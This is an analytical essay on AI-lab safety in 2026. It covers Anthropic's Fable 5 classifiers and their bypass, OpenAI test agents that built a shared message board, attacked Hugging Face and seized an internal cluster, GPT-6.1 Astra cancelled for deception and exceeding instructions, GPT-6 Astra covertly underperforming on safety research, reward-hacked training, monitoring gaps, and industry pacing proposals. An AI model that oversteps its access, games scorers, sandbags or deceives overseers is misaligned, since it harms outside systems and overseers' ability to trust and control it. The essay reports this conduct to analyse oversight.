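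Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. A caption in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reads "Anthropic initially deemed the model too dangerous to release", but Fable 5 was a newer model of the same class as Mythos Preview. Anthropic also released Fable 5's underlying model to the Glasswing partners as Claude Mythos 5, without some of the safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that this release was in collaboration with the US government.

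The main safeguards in Fable 5 are classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations for signs of misuse. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. The same happens with suspected distillation, which means using the model's answers to train a competitor. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the classifiers.

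Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests. Suppose people send 10,000 requests about software security, and ten come from attackers. At one setting, the classifier blocks eight of those ten and about 100 harmless requests. A stricter setting blocks all ten but also about 500 harmless requests, which is about 200 more false alarms for each additional attacker's request blocked. Anthropic chose a much stricter setting than in any earlier launch and called the extra strictness a "safety margin". It did this partly for speed, since a more precise filter would have taken longer to build and Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release Fable safely as soon as it could.

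Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bounty program without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a range of harmful behavior. The AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards one in what Anthropic called "a brief initial testing window", so short testing periods continued after 2025.

Anthropic also began to store all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. This policy is closer to safe operation than anything else in the launch. Business customers had to let Anthropic store their traffic too if they wanted the model.

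Anthropic left its safeguards on work to develop frontier language models out of the launch post's list. It explained them in the system card, citing concern about speeding up AI development, but a customer doing such work could easily have missed them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* objected more strongly to these safeguards than to the cybersecurity and biology filters, which it considered frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's views.

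### Nineteen days offline

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 came back on July 1.

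Anthropic argued that the danger was minor because every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. If its tests are right, the government took a popular product away from everyone over something that much weaker models could do. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding.

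The government imposed the suspension, so its expense is weak evidence of Anthropic's priorities. Better evidence is that Anthropic moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards. But Anthropic could not have sold Fable 5 without the filters, so the transfer also helped the company ship its most capable product.

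Anthropic started loosening Claude Fable 5's biology filters within weeks. In August, as it had said in June it would, it cut the number of biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). A filter that blocks most biology questions makes a model of little use to biologists. Whether the change was a sensible correction or a weakening depends on how many dangerous requests the new filter misses, which the number of blocks doesn't measure.

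### Two launch posts compared

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Its announcement and the one for Fable 5 differ a good deal:

| | Fable 5, June 2026 | Fable 5.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | A Mythos-class model "made safe for general use" | An upgrade for the most difficult technical problems |
| First results | Top scores on nearly all benchmarks tested | Software migrations, electronics, black hole physics |
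| Main paragraph on safeguards in the introduction | About 100 words, longer than the one on capability | About 55 words, shorter than the one on capability |
| Position of the main safety section | After the capability results and customers' comments | Sixth of eight sections |
| Price per million tokens (word fragments), input and output | $10 and $50 | $8 and $40 |

Anthropic's June post covers the model's capabilities first, in roughly 650 words, and then the new safeguards, in roughly 1,400, not counting charts and customers' comments. Much of the safeguards section explains why some harmless requests would fail, which customers needed to know.

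The introduction to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) moves from technical achievements to a short explanation of who can use which model, and then to speed and price. Performance, coding, cybersecurity, and science and engineering all come before "Safety and alignment". Someone who read only these two posts would conclude that the emphasis had moved away from safety.

That conclusion would be too strong. Fable 5 was a new kind of product with unfamiliar restrictions, while Fable 5.2 was its second upgrade, so Anthropic had less to explain. In between, Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 with new safeguards for businesses. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested a "new playbook" in which a more intelligent model is no longer enough and a company must also address customers' concerns. Cost was plainly one of those concerns, since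 Anthropic cut the cost of reusing already processed information by 75%.

In November, journalists reported the gains and the price. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) led with record benchmark scores and a 20% price cut. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) did much the same, but also mentioned that earlier models in the series had gone "rogue in testing".

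Most of the detail on safety is now in the system card, which far fewer customers will read. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the November models' card, which covers biological threats, hidden commands that hijack agents, escapes from test environments, cheating during training and much else. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above three out of ten for feasibility.

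Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that these results did not cross its next threshold for biological risk, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what result would have. Mowshowitz rejects outright Anthropic's decision that the model had not reached its threshold for the risk of AI speeding up AI research. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up this research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. The card is a great improvement on a launch with no document, since outsiders can see these decisions and dispute them, but Anthropic still makes them.

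Launch posts are also a biased sample, because a company doesn't write one for a model it holds back. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Three weeks after launching Fable 5.2, Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

### Benchmarks and incidents across the industry

Stanford's AI Index for 2026 covers many more developers. Almost all the leading ones report results on capability benchmarks, but their reporting on safety, fairness and other responsible AI benchmarks is patchy. A buyer can therefore compare most new models on coding or mathematics, but often not on how easily someone can get harmful answers out of them. Part of the reason may be that developers haven't agreed on which safety tests to use, though they did agree on capability tests when they wanted to show that their models were better than their rivals'.

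The index also reports that recorded AI incidents rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, after a similar percentage rise from 149 in 2023. These are incidents that someone noticed and submitted to a public database, often based on news stories, so more press attention alone would raise the number.

The count also doesn't account for how much people use AI. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, incidents per use fell by 22% even though the total rose. AI companies know how much people use their models, so they could publish an incident rate next to their benchmark scores.

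## OpenAI after its agents attacked outside systems

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack was not part of their task or instructions. OpenAI then paused some of its training, and in September it cancelled the release of a new model. But it kept announcing new capabilities throughout the autumn, and in November it released another model in the same series.

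### What the agents did

In the tests, each agent had to break into a piece of practice software, and OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards. OpenAI runs such tests to find out how dangerous a model is before choosing safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the trouble came from an internal research model that the company never intended to release.

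OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigated what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents shared a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, a small share of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. Some of those that found the board declined to help, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical".

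The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. They then gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

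Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and it announced its involvement two days later.

### Why it happened

Many of the agents were assigned impossible tasks that the test's developers had included by mistake. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI found that one of the main model's training runs had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, which may have made the model more likely to cheat in the test.

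OpenAI and the outside investigators describe the motive a little differently. OpenAI says a primary driver was looking up solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored and fool the scorer. The agents had worked out the answers early on, but expected the scorer to check how they had got them. It didn't, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The difference matters because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that already has them and is trying to conceal how it got them. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

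The incident was also a failure of safe operation. OpenAI had software that reads the reasoning a model writes out and flags dangerous behavior, but did not run it on the test. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, since it is based on the system OpenAI was using by late August, after it had studied the incident. In a separate check, giving the models the instructions and software setup of the public ChatGPT product cut their tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold.

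OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On July 5, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, the security team closed some of the gaps and cleared the board without understanding what it was. The tests resumed, and by July 8 the agents had built another board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

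### What OpenAI paused, and what it cost

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training) on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold without giving a restart date, and the run was still on hold on August 26. The company wrote that the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

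The two-week pause was short, and OpenAI needed part of it to repair its systems. It could hardly have kept training as before after its agents took over one of its own research clusters. The open-ended hold on the largest training run is better evidence of a change in priorities, because OpenAI said it wanted more proof that its models behaved as intended before going ahead.

The new monitoring uses computing power continuously. OpenAI estimates that it takes about 20% as much as the model use being monitored. This 20% is a share of the monitored work only, unlike the 20% that OpenAI promised its superintelligence team in 2023. If the monitored work took up a tenth of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would need only another 2%.

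In July, 11 days passed between the agents regaining internet access and the alert that led OpenAI to them. OpenAI now aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If the system works as described, an attack could last about an hour after detection, but it could last much longer if the monitoring misses it.

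A second reason for the slowdown was Astra, a new model that OpenAI was testing and says was not involved in the attack. On August 7, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", a threshold in its frontier safety framework. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the first time OpenAI had given it to any model. The rating means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It led to stronger safeguards and a delay of weeks, but OpenAI still released the model in September as GPT-6 Astra.

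However, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among other teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI denied disbanding the team. Moving the same people to other teams might change little, but it would have been odd to do so only weeks after the attack.

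### The warnings before the attack

On September 29 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the attack. The Straits Times reprinted the story as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). In emails seen by the New York Times, the employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures as a result.

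OpenAI's account in August makes the story more credible. The employees had complained about weak monitoring during tests, and OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored the test that went wrong. This suggests that the employees had identified a real weakness and that executives put the release schedule ahead of fixing it. Acting on the emails might not have prevented the attack, though, since they may have concerned other tests.

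The newspaper also reported that outside researchers had found flaws that let them see employees' internal messages, the company's code and ChatGPT users' conversations. The researchers said OpenAI had at first dismissed them. According to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story, employees said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the daily security decisions and that Altman was not deeply involved.

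杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes all safety concerns seriously, has internal channels for raising them, and acts promptly on flaws that outsiders report. Pusateri also said that OpenAI needed to improve faster and had slowed some of its development. These assurances mostly concern procedures, though the two employees were complaining about a decision.

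Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, called for OpenAI's management to be replaced. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, blamed poor security and careless training, but told the Times that other AI companies were not much better. Google, Meta and Anthropic had disclosed similar escapes by their systems. The Times counted more than a dozen incidents of worrying behavior by OpenAI's systems, more than at any other company. Some of that difference could come from how much each company looks for such incidents and discloses them.

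### The cancelled model and the delayed share sale

The day before the Times story, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them.

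Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra is OpenAI's clearest costly commitment of the year, and it came in the same month that Altman publicly supported slower development. The company had planned a launch, and *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement, especially at working without human help.

But it probably cost OpenAI less than it seems. An agent that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and a shop that let such an agent pay refunds would soon stop using it. OpenAI also kept selling GPT-6 Astra and launched the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol the next day.

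OpenAI has also delayed its public offering, the first sale of its shares on a stock exchange. The delay could cost the company a lot of money, but it is weaker evidence than the cancelled model because companies postpone share sales for many reasons, such as hoping for a better price or needing time to fix their accounts. A company that has just had a serious security incident also has a selfish reason to wait, since it would have to describe the incident to investors.

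### Stricter release rules

OpenAI also tightened its rules. On September 28, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. On November 18, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, use inside the company and release to customers. Models in training have no internet access. If monitoring detects one online, the work stops automatically, and OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop (日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026)).

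These measures are limits, monitoring and a way to stop a running system, so they count as safe operation, although much of it takes place inside OpenAI rather than at its customers. OpenAI says the stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Releases may well have been slower than the company wanted, but they were not slow, since it released at least seven models between September and November, including small and specialized ones.

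### Four outside assessors

In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, organizations that study AI systems. Staff from each will work as embedded evaluators, with continuing access inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organization has an agreed scope and publishes its findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organization to delay publication.

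Some redaction is reasonable, because a report could reveal security weaknesses to attackers and training details to competitors. The arrangement would be easier to trust with a fixed maximum delay and a public note wherever OpenAI removed something important.

The August investigation shows how such terms can work. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and read more than a thousand records of what agents had done. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information except the general terms of the work. The investigators reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

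The scope limited the analysis more than the redactions did. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for an analysis of July 7 to 13 only. The official period began on June 26, but nearly all the records came from those seven days. The analysis therefore missed the earlier episodes in training and most of the attack on OpenAI's own network. The agreement also ruled out examining whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much damage the agents did, and whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate, so readers have to rely mostly on OpenAI for those answers.

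The investigators also wrote that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and that this affected some judgment calls in drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions. An assessor who depends on a company's goodwill for access may soften criticism without being asked to. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure, but none of the four has one under a voluntary agreement.

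### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, a month or two after it had planned to launch the cancelled model. The cancellation worked as a safety decision if OpenAI fixed the deception in that time, but it improved safety only slightly if the new model barely passed. Outsiders would need both models' results on the same tests, and the score OpenAI required, to know which happened.

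On December 1 the UK's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Both models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network, without help, in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

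The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, since nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result still shows that OpenAI was right to call the models dangerous. But preventing customers from misusing models this capable depends heavily on safeguards, and the institute had switched those off, so the test did not measure how well OpenAI prevents misuse.

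### Three months of announcements

OpenAI announced major results in mathematics and computer science during the same months. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. OpenAI also released 722 mathematics manuscripts and withdrew three preprints a day later (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). In November it solved what Huiberts called the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, 2026). OpenAI also reported that its agents could complete 46% of the research tasks it gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

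These are OpenAI's main announcements from September to November 2026:

| Date | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| September 1 | | "Critical" cyber rating for Astra |
| September 8 | Navier–Stokes solution | |
| September 28 | | GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled, guidelines for safety cases |
| September 29 | Dots and GPT-6.1 Sol at DevDay | Safeguards for dots |
| September, other dates | GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna, first report on automating research | |
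| October 6 | 722 mathematics manuscripts | |
| October 29 | | Updated Model Spec, post on detecting misaligned models |
| November 4 | | Report on covert underperformance |
| November 5 | GPT-6 Cyber | |
| November 9 | | Control Room, for tracking and stopping AI workloads |
| Mid-November | | Agreements with four assessors |
| November 18 | Second report on automating research | *Managing frontier AI risk* |
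| November 22 | Record of progress in pretraining | |
| November 24 | Optimization results | |
| November, other dates | GPT-6.2 Astra | |

Nine of the 15 rows have a capability entry and eight have a safety entry, so the two subjects appear about equally often. The exact numbers mean little, because they depend on which announcements count as main ones.

The entries differ more in kind than in number. Most of the capability column is finished results and products, while much of the safety column is rules and plans, such as the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The report on covert underperformance is an unflattering exception. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, which it was already selling, sometimes did worse work on safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitoring mostly missed this. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about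 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when it presented the work as capabilities research. Publishing this result is better evidence of candor than publishing principles, because critics can use the result against the product.

Some entries could go in either column. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, among its safety news but labels it a product. OpenAI published the pretraining record partly to help create a common measure of progress that companies could use to decide when to stop for safety checks, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

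OpenAI seems to publish on safety much more often than it did in 2024, though the comparison is rough. Its *Safety* news page has six posts labelled "Safety" between October 7 and November 9, compared with 10 News articles given that label in all of 2024. OpenAI also publishes far more about capability, with 722 manuscripts in one day, so the share of its output devoted to safety could have risen or fallen.

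The table also gives a blog post the same weight as a cancelled product, and it has no column for staff or computing power. It includes only what OpenAI chose to announce, so it leaves out the two employees' emails.

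## The September 2026 calls to slow down and the White House accord

The attack on Hugging Face also changed what the heads of AI companies said about their industry. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Within nine hours Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had each expressed some form of agreement. Seventeen days later six companies signed a safety accord at the White House, promising more checks on their models but not slower progress.

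### From July to September 12

In July, Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had already called on the United States to create a standards body with the power to slow the industry down. It would examine frontier models before release and coordinate a response across the industry if serious risks emerged. Companies would fund the body, technical experts would staff it, and the US government would oversee it, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026). Hassabis described AI's current cybersecurity risks as an early warning, because future models could put more advanced cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities within reach.

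Hassabis modeled his proposed body on FINRA, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. FINRA is a private organization that polices American stockbrokers under a government regulator's supervision. The brokers pay for it, but most have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. If Hassabis's body had similar powers, it would be much stronger than anything the AI companies agreed to in September.

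More than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies had also signed an open letter about AI that automates its own development. They urged the government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" it (Fist and Khan, *Should we pace AI self improvement*). They were asking for the means to slow down but had not yet called for a slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the letter, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists Amodei among the signatories.

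Then an Anthropic researcher resigned with what Huamani and Chan call a "dire warning" about the threat AI poses to humanity. Congressional elections were less than two months away, and legislators were begging the speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) thought that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

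Amodei published an essay of about 3,800 words at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday, September 12. Musk endorsed it an hour later, Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) begins with Anthropic's original strategy, which was to build AI carefully, succeed commercially and so push its rivals to compete on safety. Amodei still defends that strategy, but over the previous few months he had come to believe that spending money on safety was not enough, because safety work needs time to keep up with the models.

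Amodei had seen little sense in the 2023 proposals to pause AI, since nobody could explain what to do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, so researchers who wanted to prevent such behavior had almost nothing to study. He compares studying it in those models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

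This argument is only half convincing. Researchers do learn more about how models misbehave from better ones. But Amodei also wants time for the public to debate how society should use AI, and that debate could have started in 2023 without better models. Drafting laws and training inspectors could also have started then.

Two developments changed his mind. He writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is doing more of the work of building the next generation, which is called recursive self-improvement. This is a problem for safety because testing may not speed up as much as development. If a company needs two months to test a model, and AI cuts the time to build one from six months to six weeks, the next model is ready before the staff have finished testing the last one.

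The other development was the attack by OpenAI's agents. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He points out that other companies, including Anthropic, have had similar but less severe incidents, and argues that every frontier company should act as though this one had happened to it.

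That forecast requires models to become much better at hacking while behaving just as badly. The AI Security Institute's December test of OpenAI's models suggests that Amodei was right to expect better hacking. The evidence on behavior is harder to interpret. OpenAI tightened its monitoring after the attack, but it also had to cancel a model because it was deceptive in the month the essay appeared.

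Amodei would use the extra time to study current models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong otherwise. He believes that even one or two more years of this work, before models reach critical capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

### What Anthropic promised to do alone

Anthropic committed on its own to one of the three steps in Amodei's plan, which is to give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. Huamani and Chan report that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models and how the finished models behave. Amodei considers this access the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Without it, outsiders would have to rely on a company's own account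 of its pace.

Another step is for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledges that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support. Antitrust law is the obvious obstacle, because competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Altman told people not to wait for government support, and said OpenAI didn't need legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

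The remaining step is for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. Amodei thinks a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Agreeing to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and agreeing on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent. The comparison is a little optimistic, because satellites can spot missile silos more easily than outsiders can measure a training run inside a data center. Amodei does acknowledge that verification would be a serious challenge.

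Anthropic's own commitment did not slow anything, because evaluators can observe a company without limiting its speed. The slowdown depended on rivals and governments, and Anthropic had explained why before the essay came out. In a passage that Downes (2026) quotes in a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the company argued that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing. The argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient, because a company that makes it gives up nothing until others act.

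### How much time a slowdown could buy

Berkowitz quotes Amodei on the plan's main limit, which is that American companies can't slow down by more than their lead over China, or Chinese projects will overtake them.

Suppose American companies would reach some dangerous level of capability in 12 months at full speed, and Chinese projects are nine months behind. The Chinese projects would get there in 21 months, so American companies could take that long without falling behind. That would give them nine extra months for safety work, which is less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. A three-month lead would give them only three extra months.

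So an agreement with China matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. Lifland would prefer to go further by pausing AI research soon and then negotiating.

The mathematician Olle Häggström also thinks slowing is not enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to about 50 in thick fog, knowing that the Grand Canyon is somewhere nearby. In Häggström's view, the driver needs to stop. The analogy leaves out Amodei's reason for continuing slowly, which is that studying today's models should help researchers locate the danger as they go.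 If Amodei is wrong about that, Häggström's advice is plainly better.

### Slower gains, not only safer releases

Amodei had asked for something narrower in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he complained that AI was moving far faster than political institutions. According to a summary, *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), he proposed a system modelled on the US aviation regulator. Outside testers would examine models above a certain size for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and the government could block unsafe releases.

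Such a rule addresses deployment safety, and under it a company could improve its models as quickly as it wanted, provided each passed its tests before going on sale. In September Amodei asked for the improvements themselves to slow down, which would affect models that no customer ever sees.

Most of the trouble in the summer's Hugging Face attack came from an internal research model, which a test before release would not have covered. Recursive self-improvement also happens inside the company, so a lab could withhold its best model from the public for a year, appear very cautious, and spend that year using the model to build a better one.

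A real slowdown would also require companies to give something up, unlike another safety policy. But Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and that progress "will still seem fast". Anthropic first gave figures for a slowdown in a second essay in November.

### What Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed

Berkowitz wrote that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace and now put safety ahead of growth, "even at a cost". That claim is overstated, because the other three leaders agreed to quite different things.

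Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" above a quotation from the essay. He offered no plan and made no commitments for his company. His endorsement was still a surprise because he had stayed out of the industry's other recent calls for a slowdown, though he had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, as Grech (2026) points out in *Dario Is Right*.

Altman was more specific. In a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and wrote that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. He also promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access, as Anthropic had. Apart from Anthropic's own, this was the only promise made that day that anyone could later check, but it did not cover the pace of development.

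Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed working through. That was cautious, given that in July he had proposed a body with the power to slow the industry. His plan would have done more to restrain Google than the step Anthropic took in September. But the US government would have to create the body, so Google could support it without changing anything until then.

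The agreement was unusual for companies that compete so fiercely. As a commitment, it came to two promises to let outsiders in.

### Trump's rejection and Sacks's dare

President Trump rejected a slowdown during a visit to Ireland, saying it would give China an advantage, and blamed the worries behind the idea on unnamed "negative forces". On September 14 he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the country already had one. Grech, who collected these remarks, noted three days later that neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended their position since.

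On the night of September 12, David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their appeal for a slowdown was only a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt.

The challenge is only a partial test of a company's sincerity. If a company slows down when nobody forces it to, it probably means what it says. But a company that keeps going may also be sincere, if it expects a less careful rival to take its place. OpenAI partly met the challenge on September 28 by confirming that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but it launched another model the next day.

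### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump and senior executives of six companies signed the accord on September 29. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Altman was on stage at DevDay that day. The accord has one page of text and one page of signatures.

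The accord's title comes from a separate order. On the same day, Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). AI researchers normally reserve that term for systems much smarter than people, so the safety agreement has a name that advertises capability.

The accord has four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

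- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure their models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
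- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

These layers match the problems in the July attack quite well. An internal team responsible for checking that monitoring was on might have noticed that OpenAI wasn't running it on the test that went wrong. The board committee is less reassuring, because OpenAI already had one when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

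The accord covers the monitoring and repair parts of safe operation, and it extends both to models in training. Amodei had mainly asked for a limit on how fast companies improve their models, but none of the accord's layers sets one. The layers also include no condition for stopping, although all six companies had accepted one when they joined the Seoul commitments. The accord is therefore more detailed than the Seoul commitments about who checks whom, but weaker about what happens when the checks find a serious problem.

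The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Trump called the accord morally binding, but for now it creates no legal duties, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, and it includes no penalty for violations and nobody to enforce it.

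The accord sits beside the two earlier proposals like this:

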